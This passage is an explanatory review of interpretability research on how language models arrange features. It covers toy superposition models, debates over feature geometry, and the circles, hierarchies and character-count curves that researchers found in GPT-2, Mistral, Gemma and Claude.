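A negative bias removes some of this false signal by lowering every output, but it also lowers the correct reading. The network can compensate by making its directions longer. For a feature with value 1 to come out as exactly 1, the squared length of its direction must be $1 + |b|$. The table compares three biases under this condition. The last column is the squared error, summed over the five outputs and averaged over all values of the single active feature.

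| Bias | Squared length | Neighbours' false reading when the feature is 1 | Output when the feature is 0.5 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.50 | 0.064 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.171 | 0.40 | 0.018 |
| −0.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.032 |

The largest bias removes all the interference from a single active feature, but it also distorts weak activations and erases any below 0.31. The smaller bias does better overall even though it leaves some interference. The networks Elhage and colleagues trained also have a slight negative bias, and their directions do not lie on the unit circle.

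The bias also makes the pentagon worthwhile. If features are so rare that two are almost never active together, storing four of the five as opposite pairs and dropping the fifth gives an average error of about 0.067. The pentagon without a bias is barely better, at 0.064.

When two features are active, the result depends on which two. Suppose both have value 1 and there is no bias. If they are neighbours, the outputs are

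$$(1.309,\ 1.309,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0),$$

so the network identifies the right features and overestimates each by 0.309. If they are features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, the outputs are

$$(0.191,\ 0.618,\ 0.191,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The inactive feature 2 now has the strongest reading. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector in the direction of feature 2, so the compressed numbers are the same as if feature 2 alone were active with value 0.618. A bias can't fix this, because the information about which features were active is lost.

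The pentagon therefore works only when such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 20% of the time, inputs with exactly one active feature are only twice as common as inputs with two. At 5%, they are nearly ten times as common.

### Regular shapes for independent features

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 equally important, independent features into 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

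$$D_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2 + \sum_{k\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_k)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$. If all directions have length 1, each member of an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. For a corner of the pentagon, the denominator is $1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2 = 2.5$, so $D_i = 2/5$. The values for the five corners sum to 2, the number of dimensions they occupy.

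The measured values clustered at a few fractions between 0 and 1, each of which matched a regular shape. Besides pairs and pentagons, there were triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and square antiprisms (3/8), which are cubes with one face twisted by 45°. Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. Such shapes, in any number of dimensions, are called polytopes.

Spreading features apart to limit interference resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. In 30 dimensions, however, the features form many small shapes rather than one large one. These shapes lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. This limits how many false readings can add up at one output.

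The shapes also deform when the features are not identical. If one of five features becomes rarer than the rest, the others move toward it and the pentagon stretches. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement switches to two opposite pairs, and the network no longer stores it.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of these results, so a bug is unlikely to explain them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model, and they consider it much less likely than superposition to appear in real networks.

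One reason for caution is that two dimensions are unusually crowded. In a space with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. A network with that much room may have little to gain from an exact polytope. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a feature is only useful if later layers can recover it. Elhage and colleagues adapt a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, under which the number of recoverable features at a given sparsity grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

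### Features that occur together or exclude each other

Real features are rarely independent. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same pictures, while a word is rarely both French and German. Elhage and colleagues imitated correlated features like fur and ears by making all the features in a set switch on and off together, with independent values when on. They imitated anticorrelated features like French and German by allowing at most one feature in a set to be active at a time.

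Correlated features ended up at right angles when there were enough dimensions. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair were perpendicular to each other. With two correlated sets of three in three dimensions, the feature directions often formed an octahedron whose opposite corners belonged to different sets. A larger network stored two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the directions within each set were almost perpendicular.

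When three pairs of correlated features had to share two dimensions, they could not all be at right angles, and the members of each pair ended up side by side in a hexagon. This is the better compromise because, as in the pentagon, two neighbours that are active together only slightly inflate each other's readings, while two features that point in nearly opposite directions almost cancel.

On denser data, the two features in a pair merged into a single direction representing their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and the network no longer represented their difference. No pair merged when features were active up to 5% of the time. One pair merged at 5% to 15%, and all three pairs merged at 25% to 50%. At still higher densities, the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which data vary most.

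Anticorrelated features ended up opposite each other. This adds no error, because the two are never active together and the ReLU removes the negative interference when one of them is active.

In all of these arrangements, a feature's placement depends on how often it is active, how much it matters to the loss and which other features it occurs with. It doesn't depend on what the feature means, because artificial features have no meaning.

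### Three versions of the hypothesis

Researchers who cite the superposition hypothesis do not always mean the same claim. Three versions make different predictions about feature geometry.

The strong version holds that any nearly perpendicular placement of features works equally well. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* attributes this view to someone who explains an activation space by listing its features and treating their locations as random. A direct test would move a network's features to a different, randomly chosen set of nearly perpendicular directions and retrain the layers that read them. If the network still performed worse after retraining, the strong version would be false. A pattern that random placement would almost never produce, such as the weekdays lying on a circle in calendar order, is less direct evidence against it, because the pattern could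 be a by-product of training that the network never uses.

The middle version holds that the total interference on each feature matters, but not which features cause it. A reader who proposed this wording in a comment on the same post considered the claim already falsified. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar view as the standard picture, in which interference is noise that a network keeps small and filters out. Some evidence supports the first half of the claim. In the toy model, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

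The second half is false if the network gets worse when features exchange positions while the total interference on each stays the same. In the pentagon, every corner receives the same total squared interference, 1.5, whichever feature is placed there. But if two of the features are always active together, with value 1, while the rest are off, the squared error is 0.19 when the two are neighbours and 1.69 when they are not. The experiments on correlated features, in the same paper that made superposition popular, therefore contradict both the middle and the strong versions. The middle version could still hold for language models if most of their features were close to independent. Evidence against this would be that related features consistently have higher cosine similarities than unrelated ones, and that exchanging their positions makes the model worse.

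The post also considers a fallback for the strong version, in which the correlations between features determine all the structure that matters. The same reader objected that this concedes everything, because the correlations between all pairs of features fix their arrangement apart from a rotation. The objection is right if "correlation" means the cosine similarity between two directions. If it means how often two features occur together in the data, the fallback is a testable prediction, which would be false if features with the same pattern of co-occurrence had systematically different geometry.

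The weak version says only that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, whose placement may carry any structure at all. A circle of weekdays is no threat to it. What would refute it is information that a network stores and uses but that no such sum can express. Elhage and colleagues give an example of how two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 could share one number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx\rfloor + y}{Z},$$

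where $\lfloor Zx\rfloor$ is $Zx$ rounded down. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, the result is 0.352. The first decimal gives $x$ roughly and the remaining digits give $y$, so neither number has a direction of its own. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks make much use of such codes, which are hard to learn and need decoding before a layer can compute with them.

The weak version has survived one serious test. Researchers trained a language model on random legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but a linear one, which can only measure directions, could not. Christopher Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested that the model might still use directions, but for different features. Neel Nanda then found, as he describes in a comment on the paper, that a linear network can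 read whether a square holds the current player's piece or the opponent's, rather than whether the piece is black or white. Editing the activations along these directions made the model play legal moves for the altered board.

The Othello result also shows that the weak version is hard to refute, since a failed search for directions may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong features. It is also hard to refute if the dictionary can be any size, because a dictionary with a separate direction for every activation in a dataset would reproduce them all perfectly with one active entry each, whatever the network was doing. A fair test has to limit the dictionary's size and check its features on new inputs.

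## The argument that feature placement is left unexplained, 2023 to mid-2024

Bricken and colleagues began their 2023 work with a picture from the toy models, in which features repel one another and spread out roughly evenly. They used sparse autoencoders to compare it with a trained language model and concluded that this picture was missing something crucial.

The arrangement of the features would mean little if the features themselves were not interpretable. One of the researchers scored the interpretability of 412 samples from the activation ranges of 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron represented. The language model Claude was also given a description of each feature or neuron and had to judge which tokens it made more likely. Claude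 was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Maps of decoder vectors

Bricken and colleagues then used UMAP to map the decoder vectors from the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features together. UMAP places high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping each point close to its nearest neighbours where possible. Features for base64 formed one cluster, features for Arabic script formed another, and there were many more. UMAP can produce clusters even from noise, but noise would not explain why features with related descriptions ended up together, because UMAP receives only the vectors and not the descriptions.

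One reason for such clusters, based on the toy models, is that related features tend to be active together. Bricken and colleagues suspect it matters more that neighbouring features have similar effects on the output. For example, their base64 features for letters and for digits predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. In a one-layer model, a feature's direct effect on the logits is its decoder vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so two vectors that point almost the same way have almost the same effect.

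Larger dictionaries made the clusters denser. In one of these dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose predicts words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning predicts "dataset". As a dictionary grows, features can both split and merge, so the splitting does not follow a simple tree.

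Bricken and colleagues also considered that the model might represent some features as continuous curves or surfaces, which they call feature manifolds, rather than as single directions. No finite list of directions describes a manifold uniquely, so larger dictionaries would cut it into smaller pieces. This might account for some of the splitting.

### Circles for days, months and years

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features of this kind. People were already discussing an earlier version of the paper in mid-2024.

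Two directions that often appear together do not automatically make a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example. Both apply to every place name, but they treat the two as independent of each other, so one can describe them separately. Their definition excludes such cases. Let $f$ be the vector that a candidate feature takes on the inputs where it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits $f$ into parts $a$ and $b$ whose distribution has one of these forms, in lightly adapted notation:

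$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

In the left-hand form, the parts are independent. The right-hand form is a mixture, in which $b$ is exactly zero on a fraction $w$ of the inputs. Only a lower-dimensional feature is present on those inputs, and they do not overlap with the rest. A set of dog breeds with one direction per breed would be a mixture. A feature that fits neither form under any rotation is irreducible.

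A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, depend on each other however the axes are rotated, and its points do not concentrate on any one line. On a circle of radius 1, for example, $b$ must be 0 if $a$ is 1, and must be 1 or −1 if $a$ is 0.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Bigl(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Bigr)$$

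The separability index $S$ uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one part reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that any narrow band can contain, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ setting the band's width. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. An artificial irreducible feature that Engels and colleagues built as a check scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and an artificial mixture scored 0.37 bits and 0.64. The weekdays in GPT-2 scored between the two, at 0.95 bits and 0.475. The scores show a degree of irreducibility but do not settle on their own whether a feature is irreducible.

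Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by considering how an SAE should represent a circle. Two decoder vectors are enough to span the plane, but then both features must be active on almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A larger dictionary reduces this penalty by spreading many vectors around the circle and using only those near each point. They confirmed this on artificial data, where the sparsity loss fell from 1.93 with two features to about 1.27 with ten. The ten vectors spread around the circle in positions that differed between training runs. No set of directions on a circle is the correct one, which supports the idea that feature splitting can continue without ever reaching a true list of features.

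The search had three steps:

1. Group the SAE's decoder vectors by cosine similarity.
2. Take one group and rebuild the activations using only its features, skipping tokens on which none of them is active.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and look for shapes.

Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them. They found that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. They then trained their own SAEs on Mistral 7B, with 65,536 features each. The layer 8 SAE gave about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected about 2,000. Days and months again formed circles, with a region for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and one for "winter" between December and January.

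The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures overall intensity and sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The two scores also identify these clusters without a person looking at plots, though imperfectly. Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, a combined score ranked weekdays 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the scores differently put months at 105th. Some clusters that ranked above weekdays have no obvious interpretation.

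### Changing the day inside the model

An orderly pattern in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues therefore tested 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
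| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do this arithmetic with them. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show what the model uses it for.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the day or month while leaving the prompt alone. They reduced the activation $x$ at the day's token to its five main principal components with a matrix $W$, and fitted a linear map $P$ from those to a circle, on which day $\alpha$ has the position

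$$c(\alpha) = \bigl(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\bigr).$$

They then replaced the activation with

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\bigl(c(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\bigr),$$

again in lightly adapted notation, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all the prompts, $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$ and $\alpha'$ is the new day. Everything outside the circle's plane takes its average value, so the plane is the only place in that activation where the model can still find out which day it is.

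To measure the effect, they subtracted the logit of the new day's answer from the logit of the original answer, so a negative result means that the model now gives the new answer a higher probability. In the early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day, and usually better than replacing only the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average for weekdays was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original answer.

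A weakness of this test is that the researchers supplied the calendar order when they fitted the map, and a linear map from five dimensions can arrange seven points in many ways. A second test is more convincing because it used the plane that the SAE clusters revealed. The researchers still fitted a circle inside that plane, but a linear map from a plane to a plane cannot reorder points around the centre, except to reverse them. The average at layer 8 was −2.01, slightly weaker than before. The SAE plane also transferred better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the map fitted at layer 8 gave 0.029, meaning that on average the model scored the two answers about equally.

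Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points on and off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. Intermediate times also fell in sensible places, with the activation for "very late on Monday" shifted toward Tuesday and the one for "very early on Monday" toward Sunday.

These results are strong evidence that Mistral uses the plane for this task. They do not show that the circular order is necessary, because nobody rearranged the days and retrained the later layers to see whether performance dropped.

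### A description without positions

In June 2024, Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* used the circles in an argument about what counts as an explanation. Mendel's test is that someone who understands an activation space should be able to describe it to another person in terms they both understand. The other person should then be able to build, from that description alone, a space that works equally well, even if it is not identical.

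A person who relied only on superposition would send a message with three parts:

- a list of 100 million features, each with a short description;
- the rule that the activation for any input is a sum of the vectors of the features that apply to it;
- the assurance that the position of each vector doesn't matter, so any overcomplete basis will do, meaning any set of nearly perpendicular vectors that outnumber the dimensions.

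Current SAEs would already fail because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, and because few descriptions predict exactly when a feature fires and how strongly. Mendel argues that even if researchers solved both problems, the message would still be inadequate, because the second person would put the features in the wrong places. The copy would have all the right features, active on the right inputs, but would contain less information that a model could use.

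Placing the weekdays' directions at random would lose the order of the days. If seven directions are equally spaced around a circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 for adjacent days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. (In the models' activations, the days also share a common component, which makes all of them more alike.) If the directions are random in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the similarity is close to zero for all 21 pairs, so Monday is no nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The circle also lets a layer move every day forward by two with a single four-entry matrix that rotates the plane by 103°. With random directions, the layer would need a separate link from each day to the day two later. Mistral may not use this rotation, but it is available only if the days are in order around the circle.

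The sender could include the SAE's decoder matrix, which gives every feature's position. Mendel rejects this because an uninterpreted decoder matrix explains no more than a list of the model's weights would.

This step connects the arrangement of features to the interpretability of weights by holding the decoder matrix and the weights to the same standard. If a matrix that nobody has interpreted counts as an explanation, then the network's weights already count as one and an SAE is unnecessary. Otherwise, the decoder matrix isn't an explanation either until someone can describe the pattern in it.

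The two are also connected in the computation itself. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads along the direction $k$. Leaving out biases and the SAE's error, its input is

$$k\cdot x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(k\cdot d_i),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. The position of a feature affects the neuron only through the product $k\cdot d_i$. To claim that the model uses a feature's position is therefore to make a claim about the weights that read it.

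Mendel makes the same point by starting from the data. Text contains far more structure than any current model uses, and a powerful enough probe can find patterns in the activations that the model cannot use. He concludes that researchers looking for structure should consider which computations the model can perform.

In the discussion under the post, he gives a case in which an SAE could succeed completely and explain very little. Before the first layer, each token has a fixed starting vector. An SAE with at least as many features as the vocabulary has tokens can store each of these vectors as one feature and so rebuild every vector perfectly with one active feature. Each feature also has an exact description, such as "the token *cat*". Yet training has put each vector in a particular place, and the SAE doesn't explain why it is there.

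### How common the structure might be

Mendel expects the two circles to be typical, although two examples could be exceptions. He suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers find what is easiest to see. A circle fits in two dimensions and is easy to plot, and researchers had learned to look for circles from earlier work on small networks trained to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock). More complicated arrangements could be common but go unnoticed.

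Mendel also points to the maps and to feature splitting. He argues that if the descriptions captured everything important, a UMAP of the decoder vectors should look random, but the maps are full of structure. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Anthropic's study of the much larger model Claude Sonnet found the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge close to others about San Francisco and California. Mendel doubts that labelling such a group "Bay Area" helps in general, because the label does not explain how the features within the group are arranged.

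A co-author of the circles paper replied that most of the 500 GPT-2 clusters the team had looked at did not seem interesting, and that of about 2,000 Mistral clusters, only the weekdays and months clearly did. He agreed that the picture of independent, nearly perpendicular features was wrong, but said that interesting geometry had not seemed to be everywhere in these models with this method.

Two clusters in 2,000 is a low rate, but it covers only structure that a person can recognise in a two-dimensional plot. Another reader pointed out that a shape in four or more dimensions can look quite different in a two-dimensional slice. Engels and colleagues leave open whether they found so few because few exist, or because they missed such shapes, failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, or used too weak a clustering method.

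The maps show that related features are often neighbours, and this seems to be widespread. The circles are evidence for a further claim, that a group of neighbours can have a precise internal order, but there were only a few clear examples of this in 2024. A general rule, such as the one Bricken and colleagues propose about shared effects, could explain why related features are neighbours and still not predict the order within a group.

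Other replies complicated the evidence from the circles. One reader noted that a circle is the natural way to represent any quantity that wraps around, so circles would keep turning up whether or not researchers had learned to look for them. Another examined the decoder vectors of GPT-2's weekday features. The vectors were in the right order, but the circle was much less obvious than in the rebuilt activations. Each feature also tended to fire on several days, with different strengths. Part of the circle is therefore in the feature activations, so a list of decoder positions would not capture all of it.

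### An addition to superposition or a replacement

Mendel sees three ways the missing explanation could turn out. The most pessimistic is that no general theory exists, and researchers will have to describe each circle, tetrahedron or cluster separately. He finds this plausible but thinks it is too early to conclude that it is true, and says a catalogue of common shapes would be useful even without a general theory.

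Alternatively, a general theory of how features are arranged could supplement superposition. Researchers would list the features and then use new concepts to describe where they are. The nearest existing idea was a tree built from feature splitting, in which broad features are the parents of narrow ones. Ideally, the distance between two features in the tree would reflect how differently the rest of the network treats them. But it is hard to see how a tree could produce a circular arrangement. A commenter suggested that a tree could describe the large-scale organisation, with circles appearing locally.

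The proposal by Engels and colleagues also belongs here. They keep the superposition hypothesis but let each feature occupy several dimensions:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\,f_i(x)$$

Each $f_i(x)$ is now a short vector, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. The paper describes this as a stricter version of the original hypothesis, because a two-dimensional feature can always be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones. The circles are therefore compatible with the weak version of superposition, the claim only that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. The new hypothesis explains why the weekdays share a plane, but it does not specify the shape they form there.

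The third possibility is that a better theory will replace superposition, and Mendel considers this quite likely. He illustrates it with an imaginary "semantic space" that contains a point for every sentence on the internet, placed so that the distance between two points equals the difference in meaning between the two sentences. The points would form clusters because the internet contains many similar sentences. A sentence about blue boats would be near other sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things. A clustering method would find both groups, and both would be easy to describe. But distance in meaning organises the space, and the clusters are only a consequence of that and of which sentences people write.

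If training an SAE resembles clustering, its readable features could likewise be a by-product, and their success would be weak evidence that the model computes with them. Mendel acknowledges that the activations of real language models are not a semantic space. He also accepts that the argument weakens as SAEs improve, because any rival theory would have to explain why so few features rebuild the activations so accurately. Rival theories must also explain the results of interventions. When Bricken and colleagues forced the Arabic-script feature on, their model wrote Arabic script, which would not be guaranteed if the feature merely summarized the data.

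To decide between these possibilities, Mendel recommended studying networks whose correct description is known, such as small ones that imitate a logic circuit. Researchers could work out such a network in full, train an SAE on it and check whether the features lead to the correct description. For language models, he thought there was too little evidence to settle even large disagreements. He thought it was not unreasonable to believe that geometry is irrelevant, or to believe that it shows SAEs have achieved almost nothing.

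### Whether correlations are a way out

As a refinement, Mendel lets the sender include the correlations between features and leave only the remaining details to chance. In a later review that otherwise praised the post, Scherlis wrote that this was "giving the entire game away".

If "correlations" means the cosine similarities between decoder vectors, they determine the vectors' whole arrangement, apart from a rotation or reflection. A table of these similarities therefore already contains the weekday circle and every cluster on the maps.

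But sending the table would not make the message easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary has about 8.4 million pairs of features, four times as many as there are numbers in its decoder. The 100 million features in Mendel's example would form 5 quadrillion pairs. Mendel says he is unsure whether a large correlation matrix counts as something he understands.

The refinement has more substance if "correlation" means how often features are active together, since that is a fact about the data that the sender could obtain without looking at the decoder. In the search for circles, grouping features by how often they fired together produced no interesting clusters, whereas grouping them by decoder similarity did. This one failed attempt is only weak evidence, because co-occurrence could still determine the geometry in some less direct way, and researchers later tried to derive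 the circles from the statistics of text.

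## Curves and hierarchies among features, late 2024 to 2026

### Features that fire together

Grouping features by how often they fire together had not revealed the weekday circles, but it does predict the broad layout of a dictionary. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features fired at layer 12. They counted two features as occurring together if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. Of the five measures of association they tried, the phi coefficient predicted positions best:

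$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. Suppose two features each fire in 10 of 100 blocks. Then $\phi$ is 0 if they fire together in one block, the number expected by chance, and 0.78 if they fire together in eight.

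Li and colleagues used these values, without the decoder vectors, to divide the features into groups they call lobes. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. The lobes also occupied different regions of the space. A grouping based only on cosine similarity matched the lobes better than a shuffled grouping did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier given only a feature's decoder vector predicted its lobe better than one given random vectors, by 74 standard deviations.

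These figures rule out random placement much more firmly than the UMAP pictures could. However, standard deviations here measure how certain the link is, not how strong, and with 16,000 features even a weak link would be highly statistically significant. The lobes are very broad, so they show little about how features are arranged within a topic.

### Parallelograms and the shape of the cloud

Li and colleagues also searched for a much smaller pattern, the parallelogram. In older work on word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If parallelograms are common among features, one direction represents one relation, such as that between a country and its capital.

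Li and colleagues searched SAE decoder vectors for these shapes and "found mostly noise". The shapes were also poor in the model's own early activations for word pairs with known relations, partly because the main direction of variation represented word length. The step from "Austria" to "Vienna" loses one letter and the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" loses seven, so the two steps differ even if the country-to-capital part is identical.

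They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, and the parallelograms became much clearer. But the method uses the labels, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can separate almost any small set of labelled groups. A convincing test would use word pairs that were not used to choose the directions. At best, therefore, the parallelograms are a property of the activations that is visible after a supervised projection, not a property that the SAE's features display.

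On the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of the cloud of decoder vectors along each of its principal components. The variance falls roughly as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. These exponents imply that the hundredth component has about 33% of the variance of the first at layer 0, but only about 11% at layer 12. A cloud with no preferred directions would have nearly equal variance along every component. But the variance of the activations themselves falls much more slowly with rank than that of the decoder vectors, so at least part of the steepness comes from the dictionary. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why any of these structures form.

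### Hierarchies

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) had reported a more exact pattern in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, they found that sets of categories form polytopes and that the vector for a broad concept is at right angles to the step that narrows it. If "animal" is $(1,0,0)$ and "mammal" is $(1,1,0)$, the step between them is $(0,1,0)$, so moving from "animal" to "mammal" leaves the "animal" component unchanged.

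A right angle of this kind can also appear without any hierarchy. Suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the vector for a category is the average of its words' vectors. The category of all four has the vector $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, and a category of the first two has $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$. The step from the broad category to the narrow one is $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, which is exactly perpendicular to the broad category's vector, although the words have nothing in common. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so made-up categories would give almost the same result. Park and colleagues' estimates are more elaborate than averages, but their right angles still have to be compared with those that arbitrary groups of words produce.

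Their method also handles only concepts that are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and studies such cases in the intermediate layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes a looser pattern than right angles. It examines the principal components of the vectors for symmetrical branches of WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The first components separate the largest branches, and later ones separate smaller branches within them. This order appears in both simple word vectors and large language models. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular directions.

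### A curve that counts characters

All these patterns describe where vectors lie. The clearest evidence that a model computes with such an arrangement comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. The paper examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not.

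In a dictionary of 10 million features trained on several layers at once, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that fire on overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, without using the dictionary. The averages formed a continuous twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The curve is therefore not an artefact of the dictionary. The ten features lie close to it, and mixing the two or three active at a time reproduces it with slight kinks. A linear probe also predicts the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a successful linear probe does not show that a quantity lies along a line.

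To test whether the model uses these six dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues removed them and measured the loss. It rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the activation $a$ in the aluminum prompt to

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

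The attention weights show how the model uses the curve. The line break at the end of an earlier line carries a second curve that represents the line's width. To see how a head could compare the two, consider a simplified version in which a count of $i$ lies on a circle at the angle $i\theta$ and a width of $k$ at $k\theta$. If the head rotates the counts by $\epsilon\theta$, the dot product that sets its attention is

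$$\cos\bigl((k-i-\epsilon)\theta\bigr),$$

which is largest when the line has $\epsilon$ characters left, whatever its width. On a straight line, the product would be $ik$, which only grows as the two numbers grow and has no peak at any particular gap.

Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width are most alike when the numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After multiplication by one head's query and key matrices, it is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. In a random head from the same layer, the two sets of directions are almost unrelated. Different heads use different offsets, and the model needs more than one because the first head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The sum of the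 heads separates these cases.

Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, this kind of boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Six dimensions are too few to link each of 150 counts to the right width separately, so this mechanism depends on the order of the vectors, just as a rotation that moves every weekday forward does. The result therefore contradicts the version of superposition in which only the total interference on a feature matters.

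The cosine similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart along the curve, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and treat it as a side effect of fitting the curve into few dimensions. They reproduced it in a simulation that involved no language or counting, using 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its closest neighbours and repelled by the rest. In the model, the attention calculation suppresses the false matches that ringing creates.

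Constructing the curve also takes several heads. Each important head in the first layer writes along roughly one direction, and only their sum bends, so a description of any one head would miss the shape. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Features made of other features

Character counts have a natural order that researchers could average over. Most features lack such an order, so the dictionary is the main evidence for their geometry. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary entries are basic units whose positions are meaningful.

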